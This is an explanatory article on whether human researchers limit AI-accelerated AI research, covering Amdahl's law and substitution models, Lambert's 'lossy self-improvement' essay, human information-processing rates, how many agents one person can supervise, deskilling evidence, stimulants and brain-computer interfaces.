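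At $\sigma = 0.5$, $\rho$ is 1 and the formula simplifies to

$$R = \frac{1}{\dfrac{\alpha^2}{X} + \dfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{L}}$$

Suppose 100 researchers work with AI that can do 80 per cent of the tasks. If the AI supplies as much labour as 1,000 researchers, adding 10 per cent more AI labour raises output by 6 per cent, and adding 10 per cent more people raises it by 4 per cent. If the AI supplies as much labour as 100,000 researchers, 10 per cent more AI labour raises output by only 0.1 per cent, and 10 per cent more people raises it by 10 per cent. AI labour is then so plentiful that adding more barely raises output, and further gains depend almost entirely on the people.

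With unlimited AI labour, output reaches a ceiling of

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

At $\sigma = 0$ this is exactly Amdahl's limit. The ceiling rises steeply with $\sigma$:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.5 | Limit at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times | 62 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | about 2,200 times |

People who accept the same figure for the human share can therefore disagree widely about how much it limits the speedup. Tadepalli uses $\sigma = 0.61$, which comes from Epoch AI's model of automation across the whole economy, but nobody has estimated $\sigma$ for AI labour and human labour in AI research.

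### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in his March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement* that AI progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development and expects a year or more of rapid gains, but he doesn't expect a fast takeoff.

Lambert says an intelligence explosion requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each new model brings bigger gains than the last, and that the process loses no efficiency as it continues. He thinks friction undermines all three assumptions.

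Lambert argues that the research that machines can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error rate on a test, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful product, he says more than 90 per cent of the challenge is in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, which a team has to gain without making the model worse at other things. A model that gets better at particular tasks doesn't necessarily get better at building its successor. He also recalls the excitement about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of models while he was a doctoral student, but it never changed his job.

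An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* partly supports him. Agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and they closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, which is more than tuning a few settings. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

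Applying Amdahl's law, Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. A researcher who goes from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents gains a great deal. Some people can find useful work for 30 or 40 agents a day, but he thinks few could find it for 300 or 400. The agents are also so similar that they tend to propose the same solutions. Eventually, the limits are the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take.

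The remaining friction is political, because people have to decide which projects get a company's computers. Lambert thinks a company is unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth of them for AI systems to use from start to finish on their own. He expects this obstacle to be permanent, but he doesn't consider it large.

Friction alone doesn't turn exponential growth into a straight line. If each turn of the loop would have improved a system by 20 per cent and friction halves that gain, the system still improves by 10 per cent a turn, which is exponential growth. For progress to follow a straight line, the percentage gain has to keep shrinking. Lambert argues that it does because of what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that every advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. This is the same effect as the diminishing returns in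 Jones's law, and Lambert doesn't estimate how strong it is.

No slowdown has appeared yet. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, which are the tasks where Lambert expects AI to do well.

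### How the bottleneck can give way

One of Lambert's readers at Interconnects asked whether the friction is permanent or "just today's bottleneck". If models keep taking over more of the process, the human share in Amdahl's law falls and the limit on the speedup rises. Anthropic describes people first moving from writing code to only reviewing it, then, once agents can run experiments, mostly choosing which ones are worth running. *When AI builds itself* puts setting directions at a single-digit percentage of the work. A human share of 5 per cent would limit the speedup to 20 times, and a share of 1 per cent would limit it to 100 times.

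That percentage is easy to misread, because people's share of the work can fall without saving them any time. If a team still spends 20 hours on decisions while its agents do work that used to take 800 hours, the decisions make up only 2.4 per cent of the work. But they still take 20 hours, so the original 100-hour project can't run more than five times as fast. A comment on Redwood Research's blog similarly objects to measuring the fraction of work that AI does, because having AI changes what work a company takes on. Amdahl's law should use the share of the original hours that people still have to spend.

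Companies can also rearrange work around a bottleneck. When code review began to hold up Anthropic's engineers, the company added an automated reviewer. Anthropic suggests that organisations can get better at finding and fixing such bottlenecks, and that this may be the most important skill they can have.

The simplest rearrangement is to move people to the work that causes the delay. If 100 researchers each spent a fifth of their time on decisions and agents take over everything else, all 100 can make decisions full time, and the laboratory makes five times as many. That fivefold speedup is the most that Amdahl's law allows. To go beyond it, the laboratory has to make decisions faster, need fewer of them per result or hand some to machines. For example, it could review only the changes that might do serious damage.

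Scientists' experience suggests that rearranging work takes time. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research, but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to check AI's output, so the delay had moved to later stages of their work.

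A third way to benefit despite a human bottleneck is to do far more of the work that AI makes quick. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without AI nobody would have done the work, so dividing four years by the time Claude took would overstate how much the company gained.

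The work that AI makes easy is often less valuable than the work people did before. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90 per cent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because much of the additional code has little value. The extra work is most useful where machines can also check it easily. Another of Lambert's readers argued that large numbers of agents could work on such problems without much friction, and asked whether much of AI research could eventually consist of problems like these.

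### Why the slower kind of progress sets the pace

In Tadepalli's model, AI has to become able to do more tasks and also become more efficient at them. Tadepalli calls the first kind of progress capability. It raises the human ceiling, while greater efficiency brings a laboratory closer to that ceiling. The model also counts doing a task better as efficiency, though most people would call it capability.

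The formula for $\sigma = 0.5$ shows why a laboratory needs both. Suppose it has 100 researchers:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour, in researchers | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 9.6 times |
| 80% | 100,000 | 24.6 times |
| 99% | 1,000 | 11 times |
| 99% | 100,000 | 926 times |

If the laboratory gets a hundred times more AI labour but no new abilities, the ceiling of 25 limits it. With new abilities alone, its output can't exceed that of the 1,100 researchers it effectively has. When both improve, output rises almost a hundredfold. Over the long run, whichever improves too slowly determines how fast research grows.

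To estimate efficiency, Tadepalli combined four measures of how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed result has fallen. The yearly improvement ranges from about 9 per cent on one measure to more than threefold on another. To estimate capability, Tadepalli started with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli then estimated how research work is distributed over tasks of different lengths, and concluded that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

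The 60 per cent figure is based on very little data. It comes from tasks that take people more than four hours, and METR's collection has measured times for only 15 such tasks, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Much of the work people still do in AI research, such as following a line of experiments for months, takes longer than any task in the sample.

Efficiency improved more slowly than capability in 80 per cent of the simulations. Slow efficiency progress alone prevented a self-sustaining acceleration in 37 per cent of them, and slow capability progress alone did so in 7 per cent. So in this model, the cost of running AI is more likely to be the obstacle than the tasks only people can do. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else combined. However, the model leaves out the computing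 power that experiments need, and it can represent AI with better research judgment than any person only as a gain in efficiency.

### How fast the human share has to fall

In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep accelerating even though people always keep some of the tasks, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. This differs from the usual reading of the Baumol effect.

Research staff recently grew about 2.4-fold a year while efficiency grew at a fairly steady rate. If a company stopped hiring, AI would have to raise the company's research output about 2.4-fold every year to keep efficiency growing at that rate. When AI labour is abundant and tasks come in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, the human share of the work would have to fall by about 58 per cent a year. With an elasticity of substitution of $\sigma = 0.61$, a fall of about 29 per cent a year would be enough.

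Tadepalli's central figures imply that better software alone cuts the human share of the work by 69 per cent a year, which is fast enough both at $\sigma = 0.61$ and in fixed proportions. With the lowest estimate for how task lengths are distributed, the share falls by 37 per cent a year, which is fast enough at $\sigma = 0.61$ but not in fixed proportions.

AI companies could measure the decline in the human share directly. Anthropic has started to publish how much of its research AI carries out, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Tadepalli notes that the company sorts the work into 378 categories and weights them by staff time, but publishes only the totals. AI's share rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026, so the rest shrank from 99 to 74 per cent. At that rate the rest would halve in a year, which is between the two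 thresholds. This is only a rough comparison, since AI also does much of the work in the remaining 74 per cent, and some of the gain came from larger training runs rather than better software.

Suppose people at two laboratories still have to do 27 per cent of the original research work, and AI does the rest 1,000 times faster than people could. The human share falls by two thirds each year. In one laboratory it keeps falling, and in the other it stops at 3 per cent because nobody manages to automate what is left.

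| Year | Human share, decline continues | Research speed | Human share, decline stops | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 3.7 times | 27% | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 9% | 11 times | 9% | 11 times |
| 2 | 3% | 32 times | 3% | 32 times |
| 3 | 1% | 91 times | 3% | 32 times |
| 4 | 0.33% | 231 times | 3% | 32 times |

Amdahl's law applies in every row, but the limit it sets roughly triples each year for two years. That is more than 2.4-fold, so progress accelerates in both laboratories even if neither hires anyone. Research in the second laboratory then stays at 32 times its original speed while the problems keep getting harder, so the growth rate starts to fall. The first laboratory continues to speed up, but by the fourth year the machines' own work takes almost a quarter of the remaining time, and further gains increasingly depend on making the machines more efficient.

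For the first two years, the laboratories have identical figures. An observer could tell them apart only by checking whether machines are getting better at the 3 per cent of the work that people still do.

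## How fast a person can absorb, decide and direct

In the examples so far, the human share of the work was a given number of hours or days. How far a company can reduce that number depends partly on how fast one person can take in information, decide what to do and give instructions. Psychologists have measured speeds like these for more than a century.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the speed of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such answers, or three bits.

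To express behaviour in bits, the two neuroscientists start from an observer's uncertainty about what a person will do next and subtract the variation that makes no difference to the task:

$$I = H(A) - H(A \mid C), \qquad H(A) = -\sum_i p(a_i)\log_2 p(a_i)$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the person's actions, $p(a_i)$ is the probability of action $a_i$, and $H(A \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. If the person makes no mistakes, $H(A \mid C)$ is zero.

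A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Hitting a key harder adds no information, because the text comes out the same.

Slow fingers don't explain the low number. In blindfolded speedcubing, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without seeing it. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. It has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any movement. Zheng and Meister collected many such measurements:

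| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Reaction times with 2 to 10 lamps | about 5 |
| Typing English | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters per glance | 28 to 45 |
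| Speaking | Recordings in 17 languages | 39 |

The rates differ almost tenfold, so 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The figure for speech comes from Christophe Coupé and colleagues. A syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits depending on the language, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French research organisation CNRS. Multiplying that by syllables per second gives about 39 bits per second in every language, because people speak more slowly when each syllable carries more. Zheng and Meister consider 39 an overestimate because the calculation leaves out much of the redundancy in language.

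The senses take in far more information than a person acts on. Each of the 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion bits per second in total. Roughly one bit in 100 million affects what the person does.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who did not work on the study, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and directing research is a conscious task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, interprets the 10 bits per second as the speed at which people update their goals and choices, with the details left to trained movements and the surroundings. Jiang adds that the brain might form plans faster than that, since the measurements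 capture only what people express through their bodies. Zheng and Meister doubt it, and predict that even a direct brain-computer link would carry only about 10 bits per second.

The rate may be even lower when a task is mostly selecting what matters. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They used the point at which accuracy fell to estimate a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second.

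For someone supervising agents, the exact rate probably matters less than the fact that people do only one demanding thing at a time. A person can have ten agents working at once but can think about only one. When two tasks compete, people have to delay the second, even if each is simple. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though examining them all at once would give a player a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the reason people think this way is "a deep mystery".

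### Reading and remembering

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), which combined 190 studies with more than 18,000 participants. Most people read between 175 and 300 words a minute. At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, the average is about 20 bits per second, somewhat below the range Zheng and Meister give for reading.

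Training can't raise reading speed very far. The eye takes in seven or eight letters at a glance and makes about four glances a second, or roughly 280 words a minute. Brysbaert cites a review that found that people can't read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. People can skim faster, but they understand less of the text.

People can also keep only a little of what they read in mind at once. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) brought together evidence for a limit of three to five chunks, lower than the seven or so items that psychologists had long given as the limit. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one. An experienced researcher may remember a whole experimental setup as one chunk, while a beginner has to remember each setting. Even so, someone comparing six experiments on three tests has eighteen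 results to keep track of and needs a table.

### A day's reading and a day's output

A person reading for eight hours without a pause would get through about 114,000 words. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers who run several agents at once, cites measurements of coding agents that produce 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so one agent writing continuously for eight hours produces between 730,000 and a million words, six to nine times what a person can read in that time. With ten such agents, the person could read 1 to 2 per cent of the output.

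Real agents spend part of the day waiting for tests and experiments, but even an agent that wrote only a quarter of the time would produce about twice as much as one person could read. The gap is no smaller for code. Long and colleagues cite rates of 140 to 200 lines a minute for agents writing code and 20 to 40 for a person reading it with concentration.

The amount of text per task may be more informative, because people can choose which tasks to read about. According to Long and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that its model Claude takes about 12 actions and writes about 3,200 words per user request. Reading that much takes more than 13 minutes, so a person who did nothing else could follow about 36 such tasks in an eight-hour day.

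### How many agents one person can direct

Nobody has to read everything an agent writes. Researchers who study robots have a formula for the number of machines one operator can handle, called fan-out, which counts only the time the machines actually need from the person. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003:

$$N = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

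The neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time, $IT$, is how long the operator must spend with it before it can work alone again.

An AI agent that runs for 120 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention allows a fan-out of 13. After spending 10 minutes with the first agent, the person has 120 minutes for the other twelve, and gets back to the first just as its run ends. Small changes in what the agents need can alter the number a great deal:

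| Situation | Unattended run | Person's time per run | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 |
| Runs last four times as long | 480 minutes | 10 minutes | 49 |
| Both runs and reviews last four times as long | 480 minutes | 40 minutes | 13 |
| An error stops each run early | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 |
| The person needs 10 extra minutes to recall the task | 120 minutes | 20 minutes | 7 |

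Longer runs raise the fan-out, the number of agents one person can direct at once, only if the person's time per run grows more slowly than the length of the run. An agent that works all night may make many more choices for someone to review in the morning. METR's time horizon has grown rapidly, but it doesn't measure how much attention an agent needs, so its growth doesn't settle whether longer runs raise the fan-out.

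Fan-out can also fall because the agents get better. If the agents in the example become twice as fast and finish the same work in 60 minutes, one person can direct only seven of them. Total output stays the same, because seven fast agents do what 13 slow ones did. At 10 minutes of attention per run, a person can start 48 runs in an eight-hour day, however fast the agents are. Beyond that point, the person's output rises only if each run accomplishes more or needs less attention.

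The formula assumes perfect timing, with each agent finishing just as the person becomes free. In practice, three may finish at once and then none for half an hour. Suppose the lengths of runs and interactions vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 120 and 10 minutes. By a standard queueing calculation, each of the 13 agents then waits an average of 24 minutes per run for attention, and together they finish about as much as 11 agents would without waiting. The person is still idle 15 per cent of the time.

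Measured values for robots are much lower than 13. In *Plan or not* (2014), people directed a remote search-and-rescue robot, and the fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could plan its own actions and 1.66 when it couldn't. By the formula, planning cut the share of the operator's time each robot needed from 60 to 43 per cent. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study by Olsen and Wood, in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood thought this number depended heavily on the task, and some tasks in the crowdsourcing experiments showed no such plateau.

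An operator can get around a plateau by sending the same command to many robots, which divides the interaction time among them. A researcher can similarly tell agents to test a hundred variants of one idea. This works as long as the variants don't each need a decision afterwards.

### People who supervise several AI agents

In the evidence so far, people also supervise only a few AI agents at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 programmers who regularly ran several coding agents at the same time. Eight usually ran three, and most ran two to four. The most anyone had supervised directly was eight, though one programmer also sent small, separate problems to as many as 20 agents in the cloud.

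If three agents keep a person fully occupied, each agent works alone for only two minutes for each minute of attention it gets from the person. The interviews suggest this ratio is about right for programming. One participant who ran five or six agents was almost always answering their questions or redirecting them, and compared it to "full-time coding again".

The programmers described the problems that the fan-out table treats as extra minutes. One returned to an earlier window and could no longer remember or find what they had told the agent there. Another let agents work on overlapping parts of a program, and reconciling the results took longer than doing the jobs in sequence would have. Agents often sat idle because nobody noticed they needed an answer. In a separate survey of 16 programmers, 14 found switching between agents mentally taxing, 11 had missed changes in an agent's status,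 and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions. Long and colleagues did not measure how much time these problems took, so the interaction time for AI agents remains a rough guess.

The same 16 programmers then took part in an experiment. Each had two sets of six small programming jobs and 20 minutes for each set. They used their agents as usual for one set and had ParallelPilot for the other. ParallelPilot is a tool that plans which jobs can run side by side, records each agent's work, and shows which agent needs an answer.

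| Result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Jobs finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents participants would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Better organisation raised the speed of work by 63 per cent without any improvement in the agents. However, the participants didn't feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting agents. They also didn't have to review or merge any code, which takes up much of the interaction time in real projects. On the other hand, nearly all of them were fairly new to running agents in parallel, and the jobs were short enough to fit six into a 20-minute session, which left little room for long unattended runs. Researchers whose agents run experiments overnight can probably supervise more of them.

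Nathan Lambert estimates that some people can find useful work for 30 or 40 agents a day, which fits this arithmetic. An eight-hour day would give each agent 12 to 16 minutes of the person's time, about as long as it takes to read 3,200 words. With 300 or 400 agents, each would get less than two minutes.

### Why bits per second don't cap the loop

At 10 bits per second, a person produces 288,000 bits in an eight-hour day. That is 36 kilobytes, less than many photo files. Most decisions take up very few bits, so this low rate doesn't imply that a loop with a person in it is already close to its maximum speed.

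Choosing one of 1,000 research proposals takes about 10 bits, or one second at the average human rate. The choice may direct months of work by thousands of computers. Jiang points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal when both speakers share a language, a history and a situation, since it only has to indicate what is new. The same is true of instructions to an agent that has access to a laboratory's code and past results. Telling it to repeat last week's experiment with twice the data takes a dozen words, and the agent can find the other details in the files.

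A person's bit rate doesn't indicate how long they will take to make a decision that requires judgment. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts how the psychologist Hick found in 1952 that people's reaction times rise with the logarithm of the number of options. At 5 bits per second, going from four lamps to eight adds only a fifth of a second. But in Hick's experiment the right answer lit up, whereas a research lead with eight proposals has to work out which one is best, and that could take a minute or a month.

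Bits don't measure the value of a decision either. Approving a $100 million training run and approving the colour of a chart each carry one bit if yes and no are equally likely. A person who makes one excellent choice a day may contribute more to the loop than one who makes fifty ordinary ones.

A person can save time by reading summaries of agents' work. If an agent condenses its 3,200 words to 100, the person needs 25 seconds instead of 13 minutes to read them, and could get through more than 1,100 tasks a day instead of 36. But the person can't weigh a problem that the summary leaves out. Participants in the ParallelPilot experiment had summaries and kept track of their agents more easily, but several measures of control did not change. Summaries also don't shorten the thinking that comes after the reading.

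These objections rule out any cap derived directly from the 10 bits, but each decision based on evidence still takes some minimum time. A 10,000-word report takes 42 minutes to read. If a turn of the loop required one person to read ten such reports, the reading would take seven hours, or about one working day. That would allow more than 200 turns a year, but actual turns still take months. Reading speed therefore can't be the main reason the human part of a turn takes weeks. Most of that time must go into thinking, discussing, checking and waiting for other people.

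Limited attention reduces how much of the work people know about before it slows the work down, as with the team that ran thirty experiments a week but had time to read only ten reports. A team can keep up the pace by making each decision cover more work, but then the agents settle more of the details without review. If the agents could produce a hundred times as much, a team that wanted to keep reading the same share would need a hundred times as many readers, or would have to hold the agents to their old output.

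## How far and how fast human ability can be raised

A laboratory whose AI agents write more than its people can read could hire more readers or try to make each person more capable. It could do the latter through better tools and training, drugs, brain implants or, over decades, genetic selection. How fast people and machines can improve together depends on the size of each gain and how soon people can repeat it.

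### Tools and training

A new tool can help within an hour. ParallelPilot raised programmers' speed by 63 per cent in a 20-minute session. Studies of AI assistants in ordinary jobs found smaller gains. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites rises of 15 per cent in the number of problems that call-centre workers resolved and 26.8 per cent in software developers' output.

Gains from AI tools tend to last only while people have the tools. In one experiment that Shen and Tamkin describe, AI helped people write better posts and performance reviews, but they did no better on later tasks without it. Another team found the same with consultants doing data science and compared AI to an "exoskeleton". This matters little to a company that keeps its tools, unless people need their own skills to notice when the tools are wrong.

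Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment at Anthropic to test whether people learn such skills while using AI. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. They all then took a quiz on concepts, reading code and finding errors, without using AI.

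The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17 per cent, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15.) The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The difference in scores was largest on quiz questions about finding errors. During the tasks, the group without AI had run into a median of three errors and had to fix them alone, while the group with AI had run into a median of one.

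Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
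| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. The comparison between people with and without AI is more reliable, because Shen and Tamkin chose at random who got the assistant. But it covers only one library, Trio, with about an hour of work and an immediate quiz. The participants earned a flat fee, were told to finish as fast as they could, and had no further use for Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than their chat assistant did, since agents leave people less to do.

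Longer studies have produced conflicting results. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned with a code generator did as well without it as those who had learned without one, both immediately and a week later. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite contests. This is only a correlation, and people who were already learning slowly may have relied on AI more. Nobody knows how common the problem is at work, because the data companies collect on AI use record how people use their existing skills far better than whether they gain new ones, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026)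 points out.

### Whether experts lose skills they already have

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average. In the three months before the clinics introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Over the next three months, the clinics switched the AI on or off depending on the date. In the 648 examinations without it, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4 per cent.

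Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested other explanations in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might change their habits. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before they ever used it. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI after it was introduced.

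In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the drop as "skill reallocation". They argued that if a tool reliably spots growths, doctors practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. In their view, this does harm only if the tool fails and nobody has kept up the old skill, so they recommended regular practice with the AI off. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own study as "hypothesis-generating".

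A Norwegian trial then tested the hypothesis with a better design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after it, not a significant change. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. Without it they dropped to 36.3 per cent, which was no different from their starting level once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. A few of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss in that group.

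The evidence that experts lose skills through AI is therefore weak, and the evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them is somewhat stronger. If both findings hold, the effect on the loop will come late, because most researchers who direct agents in 2026 learned their trade before agents could do it, and their successors will not have.

### Stimulant drugs

A stimulant takes effect within hours. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave 40 adults aged 18 to 35 single doses of methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, in four sessions at least a week apart. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken what. In each session, the participants worked on eight knapsack problems, in which they chose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A research lead who picks experiments for a fixed amount of computing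 time faces the same kind of problem.

People tried harder on the drugs. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they had on the hardest with the placebo. But they still solved about half the problems, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. Each item they moved in or out added less value than before, as if the problems had become harder by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Their first attempts were also more random. People who had made above-average moves on the placebo tended to make below-average ones on the drugs, while weaker performers improved.

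The experiment tested one dose of each drug on problems that lasted at most four minutes. A drug that makes people persist might still help them get through a long, tedious job. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* (2025), a later review, reports that methylphenidate improves working memory and processing speed and makes monotonous tasks more interesting. But in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, a drug's effect on someone's scores in simple tests of memory and reaction time did not predict its effect on their performance on the knapsack problems, so better scores on such tests are poor evidence of better research decisions.

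Stimulants also don't compound. Tomorrow's dose starts from the same brain as today's, and developing a better drug takes years.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into text or cursor movements. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates the speech sounds from the electrodes' signals, and language models find the most likely words. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with fewer than 7 by any method he had before.

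In tests with prompted sentences, the system got more than 99 per cent of words right. In daily use, 53 per cent of sentences came out exactly as its user intended, and he corrected another 13 per cent.

Other systems are in the same range. Blackwell (2026) describes a man who types by imagining finger movements, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) cites figures from Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025) puts the record at 78 words a minute, but *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026) reports that a quarter of those words were wrong.

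| Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Implant, imagined typing (Blackwell) | 22 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 |
| Implant, imagined typing (Neuralink) | 40 |
| Implant, attempted speech in daily use (Card and colleagues) | 56 |
| Implant, fastest attempted speech | 78 |
| Fast typing on a keyboard | 120 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 |

The man in Card and colleagues' study reached 2.9 bits per second with a cursor. Neuralink says that several of its users have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that people manage with a mouse. Comparisons like these are unreliable. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jones, 2026) shows that systems' scores are rarely comparable and can exaggerate how much of what a person wants to say gets through. Paradromics, another implant company, advertises more than 200 bits per second, but that is the rate at which its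 device can transmit data, and no person communicates that fast.

Brain implants can transform the life of someone who can't speak, but a healthy researcher would communicate more slowly with one than by talking. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that even a much better connection would add little. The eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting this data. Extra data would not make anyone think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it, which make up almost the whole brain, also became faster. Getting thoughts out is also hard, because each brain represents ideas in its own way and people need language to translate between them. The limit of about 10 bits per second on deliberate behaviour also suggests that a better connection would add little.

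Bostrom also considered whether a brain might learn to use an implant over the years, as a baby's brain learns to use its eyes. He argued that a brain able to do this could learn the same thing from a pattern on a screen, without surgery.

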